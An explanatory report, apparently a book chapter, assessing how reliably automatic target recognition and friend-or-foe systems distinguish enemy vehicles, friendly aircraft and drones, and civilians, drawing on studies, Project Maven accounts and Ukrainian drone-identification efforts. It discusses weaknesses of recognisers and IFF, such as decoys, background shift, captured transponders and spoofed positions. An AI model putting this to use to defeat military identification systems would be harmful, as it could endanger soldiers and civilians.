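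Researchers often report average precision, which combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs and is not the percentage of objects a detector gets right. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports it for six versions of YOLO and two of DETR, tested on 3,316 video frames of soldiers, tanks and other vehicles. The frames came from military and test sites in France and Norway and had never been public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on them.

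The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 percent, although it only had to tell people from vehicles. When the boxes had to fit more closely, no detector reached 10 percent on small objects seen from the air. "Small" meant an area below 32 by 32 pixels, so a small object could still span well over the 13 pixels that Johnson's observers needed to name a model half the time.

Some of these errors would not matter in combat. A detector trained on everyday civilian photographs sometimes drew its box around a tank but left out the gun barrel, so the box failed the overlap test. Further training on civilian drone footage raised one DETR version's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 percent, but lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9 percent. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training images. Their results are strong evidence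 against putting a freely available detector on a weapon unchanged, but they reveal little about what armies can achieve with their own data.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

A detector might label an object "tank, 0.9". This score can be read as a 90 percent chance that the object is a tank only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the objects it labels as tanks with a score of 0.9 are tanks. Testers check calibration by grouping detections with similar scores and counting how many in each group are correct.

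Training does not guarantee calibration. Many networks calculate a raw score for each type and then convert the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The conversion raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each raw score and divides by the sum of the results. With raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for car, the tank's confidence is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84

Doubling all the raw scores raises the confidence to 0.98 but leaves the tank in first place, so the label and the network's accuracy stay the same. Developers can therefore correct an overconfident network by multiplying its raw scores by the factor that makes its confidence match the share of correct answers in a test.

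That correction holds only in conditions like those of the test. Suppose a detector is calibrated on images in which half the objects are tanks, so that among objects scoring 0.9 there are 9 tanks for every object that isn't one. On a road where only 1 object in 100 is a tank, the odds that an object with the same 0.9 score is a tank are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8 percent.

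The scores also cover only the types that the network was trained to recognise. A network that must divide its total score among tank, truck and car will label a combine harvester as one of the three.

### New scenes and viewing angles

Domain shift causes the largest measured losses in accuracy, partly because a recogniser can learn the background instead of the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified the vehicle correctly 99.1 percent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around where the vehicle had been, and retrained the network. It was still correct 73.3 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

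The network could do this because the ground around each vehicle in the test images resembled the ground around the same vehicle in the training images. The network scored 98.5 percent when it was trained on the vehicle without most of its surroundings, so the vehicle is enough for a high score but not necessary. Shaya also cites an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, in which the accuracy of a classifier that had learned from whole images fell from 98 to 33 percent when the background was removed.

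The ground varies on real battlefields. Shaya trained the network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a factory, a city and woodland. It scored 96.8 percent on unused images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent in the new ones. When the training and test images showed only a square around each vehicle, it scored 30.8 percent in the new scenes. The wider background therefore explains about 8 points of the 74-point drop.

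The rest of the drop has no established cause. The squares still contained some ground around most vehicles, and 29 of the 40 types had training images from only one scene. Telling 40 civilian models apart is also harder than telling a tank from a truck, so a weapon would not necessarily lose the same 74 points. But a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes, at 16.8 percent, which suggests that adding general radar data does not solve the problem by itself.

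Shaya measured the effect of viewing angle separately, keeping the number of training images the same. Networks trained at a single downward angle scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle. The table gives average accuracy over all the combinations of training angles that Shaya tried:

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images. Shaya points out that the viewing angle is usually known, so a system could pass an image to an analyst whenever the nearest training angle is too far away. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, so the equivalent rule would be to hold fire, which would mean more missed targets.

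### Weather and partial cover

Trees, buildings, rain and snow can hide parts of a vehicle. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) simulated this on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, using CLIP models, which match images to written descriptions. They covered more and more of each image with grey shapes, in steps of 5 percent. One model was right 81 percent of the time on unobstructed images. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when six wide vertical bars covered about 80 percent of the image, and by 60.2 points, to about 21 percent, when thin streaks imitating rain covered the same share.

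The likely reason is that gaps between wide bars leave whole parts visible, such as a turret or a row of wheels, while streaks break up every part. A statement such as "the system tolerates 50 percent cover" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies what kind of cover. The simulation is cruder than real weather. Rain rarely hides four-fifths of a scene, and wet or snow-covered vehicles change in other ways.

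Van Woerden and colleagues gave the final layer of one model additional training on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. As simulated snow increased, the model kept on average 54 percent of its clear-image accuracy before this training and 36 percent after, which they describe as a loss of robustness. Multiplying the figures gives an average accuracy in snow of 30 percent before training and 32 percent after. The trained model was therefore about as good in snow as the original, but its accuracy on clear images had become a much worse predictor of its accuracy in snow.

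### Unfamiliar vehicles, decoys and deliberate interference

Shaya's results suggest that a recogniser may not give a low score to a vehicle it has not learned. Networks learned 30 types of vehicle from two angles, 45 degrees apart, and another 10 types from only one of them. When shown the 10 types from the other angle, they identified 9 percent of the images correctly and labelled 89.5 percent as one of the other 30 types. Networks trained without images of any vehicle from that angle identified the 10 types correctly 22.4 percent of the time. Apparently the first networks had learned to associate the way vehicles look from that angle with the 30 types they had seen from it.

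They named the 30 fully covered types correctly 69 percent of the time, so a user who checked only those would not have noticed the gap. The 10 types had at least appeared in training from one angle. A network without an "unknown" option cannot correctly label a vehicle that was missing from training altogether. If its developers trained it only on military vehicles, it would have to label an ambulance as one of them. Testers should therefore include many objects that the software has never seen, particularly civilian ones, and count how often it labels them as targets.

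A decoy reproduces the features that a recogniser, or a person, associates with a target. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A wooden launcher has no warm engine and transmits no signals, so a weapon that combines several sensors is harder to deceive. But decoy makers can imitate some of those features too.

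Attacking an enemy decoy alone in a field mostly wastes ammunition. If the decoy is next to a house, the attack also endangers protected people for no military gain. Detection scores do not show this risk unless the test includes decoys and counts them separately.

Researchers have also designed visual patterns that make software miss or mislabel an object that a person would still recognise. Van Woerden and colleagues note that CLIP models withstand some image changes better than older classifiers do, but still lose much of their accuracy when somebody designs the change to mislead them. How much they lose depends on how much the designer knows about the software and whether the pattern still works as distance, angle and light change. Shaya and the other two teams did not test against an opponent. Accuracy could be lower against somebody trying to cause errors than under random rain or bars,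 so a weapon needs a separate test in which an independent team tries to mislead it.

### Project Maven's accuracy

The best-known comparison between people and recognition software comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024) reports that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven's figure was closer to 60 percent. Experts told Bloomberg's reporter, Katrina Manson, that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30 percent when the image contained snow or cloud or when the software was searching for a new type of object.

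Bloomberg's account does not describe the test or give the number of images. It also does not give the false alarm rate, which is critical for a weapon. Maven might have found 60 percent of tanks while mistaking other things for tanks either rarely or constantly.

Accounts of Maven's early performance may differ because one reflects recall and the other precision. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, put its accuracy at about 80 percent a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's later book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true if, for example, the footage contained 100 vehicles and the software found 80 of them but also drew 100 false boxes. Its recall would then be 80 percent and its precision 44 percent.

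The Maven figures also fit what Shaya measured under controlled conditions. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It also mentions trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Without a description of the tests, these numbers are more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

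Maven has changed a great deal since. Bloomberg reports that it went through more than fifty rounds of improvement in the first ten months of its use for Ukraine, and that the Americans retrained the algorithms on fresh satellite images of Russian tanks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over most of Maven in 2023, also claims progress on accuracy. NGA's undated page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists objectives that Maven has helped with, including improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. The page gives no figures, so outsiders cannot check how close the models have come. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has accredited two models, one of them Maven's, against formal criteria. Accreditation is useful, but a commander would still need the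 error rates for his own terrain and season.

Progress in recognising targets for analysts has not carried over easily to weapons. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones that the United States is developing. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese ships, and the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson attributes the poor results partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many different drones, so the results do not show that recognition itself is impossible.

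### When both armies drive the same tank

Recognising a vehicle's model does not always reveal which side is using it. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, and each also uses vehicles it has captured from the other. If an area contains 30 enemy and 20 friendly T-72s, a weapon that attacks every T-72 it finds will hit its own side in 40 percent of its attacks, even if it recognises every T-72 correctly.

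Recognition benchmarks do not test whether a system can tell friendly vehicles from enemy vehicles of the same model. MSTAR and the images used by van Woerden and colleagues both include the T-72, and both give every T-72 the same label regardless of which side operates it. Recognising the model does help when the two armies use different equipment, unless allied or captured vehicles put the same model on both sides.

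Painted markings can distinguish two tanks of the same model, but they are much smaller than the tank. If a letter is 60 cm high and software needs 13 pixels to read it (a rough analogy with Johnson's figure for identification), the camera in the earlier example would have to be within about 470 m, compared with 1.8 km to identify the tank's model. Mud can cover the letter, the enemy can copy it, and radar does not show it. A weapon usually has to determine which side a vehicle is on from something other than its appearance, such as its reported position or a reply to a coded signal.

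### Distinctive targets such as air-defence radars

Some equipment, such as air-defence radar, is easier to recognise. An air-defence radar is large, few civilian objects look like it, and it must transmit to work. Software can compare its pulse patterns with a library of known signals, and a sensor can detect the pulses in darkness or through cloud, whatever the radar's paint or background. As with a warship, identifying the type of equipment is also nearly enough to establish that it is a military objective.

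The difficulty with people is establishing their status rather than detecting them. In the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, no detector exceeded 60 percent on the stricter measure except when finding people who appeared large in the image.

Close-in guns that defend ships and bases use an even simpler target profile. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that systems such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper have raised fewer concerns partly because they search the sky for projectiles. They also stay in one position, with their users nearby. An incoming missile's speed and path distinguish it from most other objects, so the system does not need to recognise its model.

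The Harpy, the radar-seeking munition described earlier, shows the limits of this advantage. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article that argues for a ban on autonomous targeting, explains that the Harpy checks a signal against its database to determine whether the radar is friendly. An error in the database can therefore make it attack the wrong target even if the sensor works perfectly. The Harpy also cannot determine from the signal whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school or hospital.

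The argument for distinctive targets is that few civilian objects resemble them. This is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but neither the article nor Kayser and Pletsch's discussion of air-defence guns gives an error rate. A test should still include the transmitters most likely to cause confusion, such as weather, airport and ship radars. It should also include friendly radars of the same type as the enemy's. Russia and Ukraine both operate the S-300 air-defence system, so radars can present the same problem as the shared T-72.

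## Identifying friendly forces

An army can tell its own equipment from identical enemy equipment only if it has information that the enemy lacks. In identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, that information is a secret code. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can be weak evidence that it is an enemy. Most small drones carry no transponder and so never reply.

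### Coded challenges and replies

An IFF system consists of an interrogator, usually mounted with the radar of whoever may have to shoot, and a transponder on each friendly aircraft. Both hold the same secret key. In outline, an exchange has four steps:

1. The interrogator transmits a challenge that contains a fresh number.
2. The transponder combines that number with its key and transmits the result.
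3. The interrogator does the same calculation and checks whether the two results match.
4. The direction of the reply and the time it took give the aircraft's position, so the software can mark the right radar track as friendly.

In a toy example, the key is 7 and the rule is to multiply the challenge by the key and keep the last two digits. A challenge of 12 gives a reply of 84. An enemy who records that reply cannot reuse it when the next challenge is 31, because the correct reply is then 17. He could work out this simple key from a single exchange, but real systems use ciphers designed to keep the key secret even if he records a large number of them.

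An enemy who captures a working transponder may get the key with it. Armed forces change keys at fixed times, usually every day, so that a captured transponder soon stops giving correct replies. Every friendly interrogator and transponder has to switch at the same moment, and an aircraft with yesterday's key looks the same as one with no transponder. Crews can reduce this risk by loading keys in advance. General Dynamics Mission Systems, an American manufacturer, advertises an IFF encryption unit that stores three months of keys in encrypted form.

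### What Mode 5 adds

Mode 5 is the current US and NATO military standard for identifying friendly forces. It replaces Mode 4, part of the older Mark XII system. When Mark XII was 40 years old, the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported that it had problems with limited range, garbled replies and interference from civil air traffic control.

The best public account of Mode 5's performance comes from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. Its 2014 report, *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, describes stronger encryption of challenges and replies and two other changes that matter for target discrimination.

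A random delay before each reply helps keep replies from different aircraft from overlapping. Radio waves travel 300 m in a microsecond, so if one aircraft is 150 m farther away than another, the round trip is 300 m longer and its reply to the same challenge arrives one microsecond later. Replies that last longer than that overlap, and the interrogator may be unable to read either. Because the delays change each time, two replies that overlap once will probably not overlap again.

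"Lethal interrogation" is a last challenge that a shooter sends just before firing. A Mode 5 transponder replies to it even in standby, so a pilot can stay silent to avoid detection and still have some protection from friendly fire.

Mode 5 also has a level at which an aircraft broadcasts its position from satellite navigation. A presentation by the manufacturer Telephonics describes receivers that locate the aircraft from these broadcasts without transmitting anything themselves.

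In June 2013 the US Navy led a two-week test off the East Coast in which American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties. Identification equipment from different manufacturers worked together on aircraft including F-15 and F-16 fighters, several helicopters and the E-2C radar plane. The weaker results came from the systems most likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft: Patriot, the Army's air defence missile system, and Aegis, its counterpart on warships. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that both needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation, the function meant to prevent such shootdowns.

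Two other problems came from documentation and message standards rather than radio or encryption. Aegis could not join the test at first because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, the military data link, because they used different versions of the message standard. If a radar plane identifies a friendly aircraft but cannot send that identification to a missile battery, the aircraft remains unknown to the battery's crew.

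These results do not describe Patriot or Aegis today, because they are more than ten years old and the services were already preparing new software. DOT&E put the details of both systems' deficiencies in a classified assessment. How strongly a missing reply indicates that an aircraft is not friendly depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply, so anyone judging a weapon that relies on Mode 5 needs that rate from its most recent joint test.

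### What a missing reply means

Suppose that 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply and that no enemy aircraft replies. The table applies Bayes' rule to 10,000 aircraft, each either friendly or enemy.

| Share that is friendly | Silent friendly aircraft | Silent enemy aircraft | Chance that a silent aircraft is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
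| 99% | 495 | 100 | 83% |

A weapon that fired at every aircraft that did not reply to an identification signal would hit its own side in about one attack in twenty if the two air forces were equally numerous, and in five attacks out of six if friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered the enemy's. Reducing the share to 1 percent in the second case would require that no more than about one friendly aircraft in 10,000 fail to reply.

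A correct reply is much more informative. Suppose 90 percent of traffic is friendly and the enemy has captured enough transponders for 1 percent of its aircraft to reply correctly. If 8,550 of 9,000 friendly aircraft and 10 of 1,000 enemy aircraft reply, an aircraft that replies has a 99.9 percent probability of being friendly. That probability depends on the code staying secure, which is not guaranteed. In a report from the mid-2000s, DOT&E noted that the National Security Agency had delayed certifying the encryption computers because the basic Mode 5 reply seemed vulnerable to enemy imitation.

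IFF can therefore confirm a friend but not an enemy. The calculation also overstates the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile, because it leaves out civilian aircraft, which do not carry military keys. Holding fire when a target replies is a sound rule for an autonomous weapon, but a rule to fire when it does not reply is only as good as the evidence that nearly everything silent is hostile.

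### Why friendly aircraft stay silent

The first remedy for a missing reply is to send another challenge. Whether that helps depends on the cause:

| Cause of the missing reply | Does another challenge help? |
|---|---|
| Fault or battle damage | Only if the fault comes and goes |
| Wrong or expired key | No |
| Transponder in standby | Yes, if both sides' lethal interrogation works |
| Transponder switched off | No |
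| Jamming, overlapping replies or a hill in the way | Often, once the aircraft has moved |
| No transponder fitted | No |

Suppose 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer a given challenge, 4 percent because of momentary problems and 1 percent because they cannot reply at all. A dead transponder, as in the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, fails every challenge. After three challenges, nearly all of the momentary failures have cleared, but the 1 percent remains. If 99 percent of traffic is friendly, an aircraft that is still silent is friendly about half the time. A designer who treated the three failures as independent would calculate that only 0.0125 percent of friendly aircraft fail all three challenges, and would conclude that silence was almost proof of an enemy.

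Failures at the shooter's end are worse because they affect every friendly aircraft at once. If the interrogator is not working, no aircraft replies, so a silent aircraft is as likely to be friendly as any other, which is 99 percent in the last row of the earlier table. A weapon should therefore confirm that it is receiving replies from known friendly aircraft before it treats silence as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

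### Reported positions of ground troops

Soldiers and most army vehicles have no IFF transponder. They usually rely on a satellite navigation receiver connected to a radio, which sends the unit's position to a shared map at intervals. American forces call this blue force tracking. The friendly positions that a weapon checks before firing come from this map.

The map shows where units were when they last reported. Part of the delay is the interval between reports, and transmission and processing add more. In an article on Ukraine's command software, the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that a vehicle observed as a target can reach cover while the report is still travelling, and that every handoff adds time. Friendly vehicles keep moving too. The table shows how far they could be from their listed positions:

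| Age of the report | Soldier walking at 1.5 m/s | Truck driving at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 m | 100 m |
| 1 minute | 90 m | 600 m |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 3 km |
| 40 minutes | 3.6 km | 24 km |

The last row is realistic for a weapon without a radio link. The American Switchblade 600 can fly for 40 minutes, according to the Polish news site Forsal.pl. If a munition with the same endurance loses contact after launch, it has only the positions loaded before takeoff, and those may be useless by the end of its flight.

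The weapon could hold fire anywhere a friendly unit might have reached since its last position report, but that area grows with the square of the time elapsed. For the truck, it is about 1.1 square kilometres after one minute and 28 after five. Software can shrink the area by accounting for roads and the truck's last direction, but the smaller area might leave out a driver who turned around. With several trucks nearby and reports a few minutes old, a weapon that held fire across all of their areas might never be allowed to fire.

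A position report can also be recent but wrong. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, found that electronic warfare in Ukraine has shifted towards spoofing satellite navigation with false coordinates. A spoofed receiver may send a false position with a correct time, so checking the report's age will not expose the error. The study also describes Ukrainian networks as designed on the assumption that connections will often be poor. A weapon that depends on reports of friendly positions needs to be designed on the same assumption, so that it does not treat a loss of reports as evidence that friendly troops have left.

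### Corridors and recognition without a transponder

Commanders can also identify aircraft by where and when they fly. An air corridor is a strip of airspace with a set width, height and period of use, inside which defenders hold fire or require further confirmation. To check whether an aircraft is inside one, software tests whether its position and the current time fall within the corridor's limits.

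A corridor needs no equipment on the aircraft, which makes it attractive for cheap drones. But an aircraft that is late, damaged or blown off course loses the corridor's protection, and the route may protect an enemy who discovers it. Every defender must also have the current plan. Ukrainian drone crews sometimes arrange an informal corridor by messaging neighbouring units to agree on the time and direction of a safe flight, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying a Business Insider report.

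If an aircraft sends no reply and has no planned route, software can still use its shape, speed, radio signals and place of take-off to help identify it. DOT&E expected future systems to combine Mode 5 with such methods to identify enemy and neutral aircraft as well as friendly ones. For example, suppose a recogniser labels 90 percent of enemy aircraft and 2 percent of friendly ones as enemy types. Among the 595 silent aircraft in the last row of the IFF table, it would pick out 90 enemy aircraft and about 10 friendly ones. About 10 percent of the aircraft it picked out would therefore be friendly, compared with 83 percent of all the silent aircraft.

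That result assumes that the recogniser's mistakes are unrelated to the transponder's failures. Battle damage could cause both, by disabling an aircraft's transponder and changing how the aircraft looks or flies. As with the shared T-72s, the recogniser cannot help tell friend from enemy if both sides fly the same model.

Recognition software should also be able to classify a target as uncertain. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times article, describes drone video in a command post that used Delta, Ukraine's battle management system. Coloured frames marked Russian equipment in green and Ukrainian forces in blue, and turned orange when the two were hard to tell apart. People watching the screens can investigate an orange frame, but an autonomous weapon would have to hold fire.

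### Why most small drones carry no IFF

Forsal.pl reports that most drones at the front in Ukraine have no advanced identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, since many are hurried designs that units modify locally and operate outside central systems. An IFF transponder adds cost and weight to an aircraft that may fly only once. Its transmissions could also reveal the drone or its unit to an enemy listening for radio signals.

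Transponders are now small enough for larger drones. Shephard Media's sponsored article *Certified Identify Friend or Foe Capability Expands the Use of Drones* says that a "micro" Mode 5 transponder was certified for military drones by February 2021. Equipping drones in large numbers is harder. The technology site ITC.ua reported in early 2024 that Ukraine was producing about 150,000 drones a month. Each transponder would need a current cryptographic key, and many drones would crash where Russian soldiers could recover the transponders.

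Ukraine and Russia both use drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. Adding a transmitter to identify these drones as friendly would break their radio silence and remove part of their advantage. A transponder that replied only to a valid coded challenge would transmit less, but it would still need space, power and a cryptographic key.

### Friendly losses among drones in Ukraine

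Ukrainian soldiers destroy some of their own side's drones. In a Business Insider report relayed by UNIAN, they describe shooting at any drone they see, jamming every radio-controlled drone in the area and cutting the cables of fibre-optic ones. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carried scissors to cut the cables. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He also defended the practice, saying that if something that looks like a drone is flying towards you from less than 100 m away, it may be better to shoot it down.

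His reasoning makes sense for the soldier on the ground, who may be killed if he waits, while a mistaken shot only loses his army a cheap machine. Such soldiers will accept many false engagements to avoid one missed target, and they would probably want an automatic gun defending them to do the same. The rule becomes dangerous when the object might have people aboard. In October 2026, *Russian Mi-8 helicopter reportedly shot down in friendly-fire incident over Voronezh Oblast* (Taradiuk, 2026) relayed a Ukrainian Telegram channel's claim that a Russian fighter had mistakenly shot down the helicopter during a Ukrainian drone attack. The claim comes from the opposing side, but it illustrates the danger to a crewed aircraft flying among drones that everybody is trying to shoot down.

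A jammer affects every receiver within range that uses the jammed frequency, without identifying particular drones. Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator, told Baker of Business Insider that his unit had recently suffered from friendly jamming. He said this often happens to large reconnaissance drones, such as Ukraine's Shark and Russia's Zala, because the two sides share frequencies. Better recognition software on the drone or the jammer's radar would help only if the operator could then jam one frequency and spare another.

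The Switchblade 600 case is a plain error of identification. Forsal.pl reports that the operator of a Ukrainian interceptor drone mistook the American-made munition for a Russian V2U and destroyed it without checking. The two are similar in size, outline and manner of flight. The video then circulated online as a successful interception. The account rests on that video, so the operator's reasons are partly guesswork. The error may also have entered the records, since whoever posted the footage as a success would presumably have reported a Russian drone destroyed.

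Soldiers may also misreport such losses on purpose. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* says that Russian troops who have not been told of friendly flight paths shoot down their own drones and pass them off as Ukrainian to collect a reward. UNITED24 is linked to the Ukrainian state and cites the Moscow Times, so the claim warrants caution. Still, the incentive it describes is plausible, and it would cause friendly losses to be counted as enemy losses.

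There is no reliable count of drones lost this way on either side. UNIAN says the Ukrainian number is unclear. As with the Gulf War deaths, even a good count would not give an error rate.

### Sharing drone positions through Delta

Ukraine's main response has been to share flight plans and positions through Delta, which combines information from drones, satellites, cameras and reconnaissance units on one map. Engineers at Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation, began building Delta in 2016, and a Ministry of Defence centre took it over in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*.

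Mission Control, a part of Delta, handles drone flights. According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, each crew enters its drone's type, launch location, route and task, and other units can then see which drones to expect. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian UAV units are actively mastering the Mission Control module* describes an earlier test version that also managed frequencies so that drones could queue for the same area.

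Use of the Mission Control module has grown quickly. In testing, 130 units flew 550 missions a day with it. When Ukraine's Ministry of Defence opened the module to all Delta users, it reported more than 300 units and 900 missions a day (*The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users*). The defence minister ordered a formal launch in January 2026, and two months after launch the ministry said all corps were using the module.

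The ministry also says that Mission Control minimises the risk of friendly fire. That is plausible, since soldiers cannot avoid attacking a friendly drone if they do not know about it. But the numbers of missions and users measure only adoption, and a unit can enter every flight correctly while a soldier about to disable a drone never checks the map. Showing an effect would require comparing friendly-fire losses per thousand flights before and after the system arrived, ideally in comparable units.

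### Drone IFF programmes

UA DroneID is a Ukrainian system that connects individual drones to Delta. Aerorozvidka and the security company Cossack Labs developed it with two ministries. It sends data about a drone and its mission in real time and shows the drone on Delta's map, so it works more like encrypted position reporting than like the challenge and reply of Mode 5.

dev.ua's *Aerorazvodka and Cossack Labs presented UA DroneID* reports from a 2025 exhibition that before the system existed, up to 50 percent of downed drones were victims of their own side's jammers, air defences and interceptors. Aerorozvidka says that friendly fire then fell by about 90 percent. If both figures held for the same units, and enemy action still downed as many drones as before, friendly fire's share of the losses would have dropped from 50 to about 9 percent.

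The developers give no method for either figure. "Up to" may refer to the worst unit or the worst month, and the 90 percent fall could partly reflect other changes in how units coordinated. Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* gives the same numbers but relies on the same original report, so it does not confirm them. ITC.ua reported that the Ministry of Defence ran a combat test with attack drones before signing an agreement on the system in 2024, but the announcement gave its purpose rather than a measured result. The developers' figures justify taking the system seriously and asking for the data.

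The system's coverage matters as much as its performance. More than 15 manufacturers had joined by the 2025 exhibition and dozens more were due to join, but ITC.ua had counted about 200 Ukrainian drone makers the year before. The developers also plan to better protect modules that the enemy captures.

Rosel, part of the Russian state-owned arms group Rostec, announced in April 2025 that it had begun testing an IFF system for drones, according to SOFX's *Russia Tests New Drone IFF System for Military and Civilian Use* (2025). The announcement is not evidence that the system works at the front.

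A map such as Delta's could prevent an autonomous interceptor from attacking many friendly drones, provided that the interceptor does not treat every unlisted drone as an enemy. A friendly drone may be missing from the map because its maker has not joined, its crew has not entered a route or its radio link has failed.

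## Recognising civilians, the wounded and those who surrender

Delta's map can show a friendly drone because somebody has entered its flight, but it does not show civilians, wounded soldiers or fighters who are about to surrender. A weapon that attacks people has to determine from its own sensor data whether the law protects them, which often depends on what they are doing at that moment. Software can recognise some signs, such as a rifle or raised hands, but the same sign can mean several things. Some of the accuracy figures that defenders of these weapons cite come from shopping photographs and a security product.

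### Four questions about a person

The main rules for wars between states are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Before attacking a person, a weapon would need answers to four questions:

| Question | Signs a sensor might detect | Where the signs run out |
|---|---|---|
| **Is this a combatant?** | Uniform, badge, weapon carried openly | Fighters without uniforms; medics and chaplains with them |
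| **Is this civilian taking a direct part in the fighting?** | Firing, aiming at soldiers, bringing ammunition to the front | Lookouts and phone calls; rifles carried for protection |
| **Is this person surrendering?** | Raised hands, white flag, weapon laid down | Gestures out of view; feigned surrender |
| **Is this person too badly hurt or ill to fight?** | Lying still, visible wounds, empty hands | Taking cover; wounded soldiers who keep firing |

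Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires the attacker to assume that they are.

### Uniforms, rifles and direct participation

In a war between states, a uniform usually shows who is a combatant. The law allows attacks on enemy soldiers even while they sleep, so a weapon that recognised the uniform would not have to predict what its wearer was about to do. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, therefore treats identifying combatants as a task of recognising objects, which machines do well. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into 1,000 categories with 94.78 percent accuracy, about the same as people. The philosopher Nathan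 Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, makes the same claim about uniforms and relies partly on the same page of the same legal article as Heller.

Consumer photographs are a poor guide to battlefield conditions, where a uniform may be muddy, half hidden and far away. The camera in the example of painted letters on tanks would have to be within about 80 m to read a badge 10 cm high, by the same rough analogy with Johnson's figures.

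Many fighters in civil wars have no uniform. In wars between states, Additional Protocol I requires fighters who cannot distinguish themselves from civilians to at least carry their weapons openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see them beforehand, but it does not govern civil wars. Additional Protocol II, which was written for civil wars, protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Wood argues that the presumption of civilian status should apply in these wars too, and acknowledges that civilians in them may need to carry weapons. Suppose 50 people in a town have rifles to protect their homes and another 10 have them to fight. If a weapon attacked everybody with a rifle, 50 of the 60 people it attacked would be civilians, even if it recognised every rifle correctly.

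The weapon would therefore have to recognise direct participation. Under the ICRC's guidance, which Heller summarises, this means a specific hostile act that would directly cause enough harm and is designed to support one side in the conflict. Firing at soldiers qualifies, and so does delivering ammunition to the front line. The person's private motives generally do not matter.

Some of these acts look like everyday life. Wood says that keeping watch, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone and carrying supplies to fighting units can count as direct participation but are hard to detect. A man phoning from a roof would look the same on camera whether he was directing mortars or talking to his sister. Wood suggests a conservative rule under which machines would attack only people who are armed and using their weapons in a hostile way, for instance by pointing them at friendly soldiers. The machines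 would treat everyone else as a civilian unless there was conclusive evidence otherwise.

This rule would spare most armed bystanders, but it would also spare lookouts. It is still hard to apply. If the software's estimate of a rifle's direction is wrong by 5 degrees, the apparent aim at 100 m shifts by almost 9 m, which may be enough to confuse a soldier with the man next door. The software also has to identify the person being aimed at as a friendly soldier and not a looter, so it depends on soldiers' position reports, which arrive with delays.

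### Surrender and wounds

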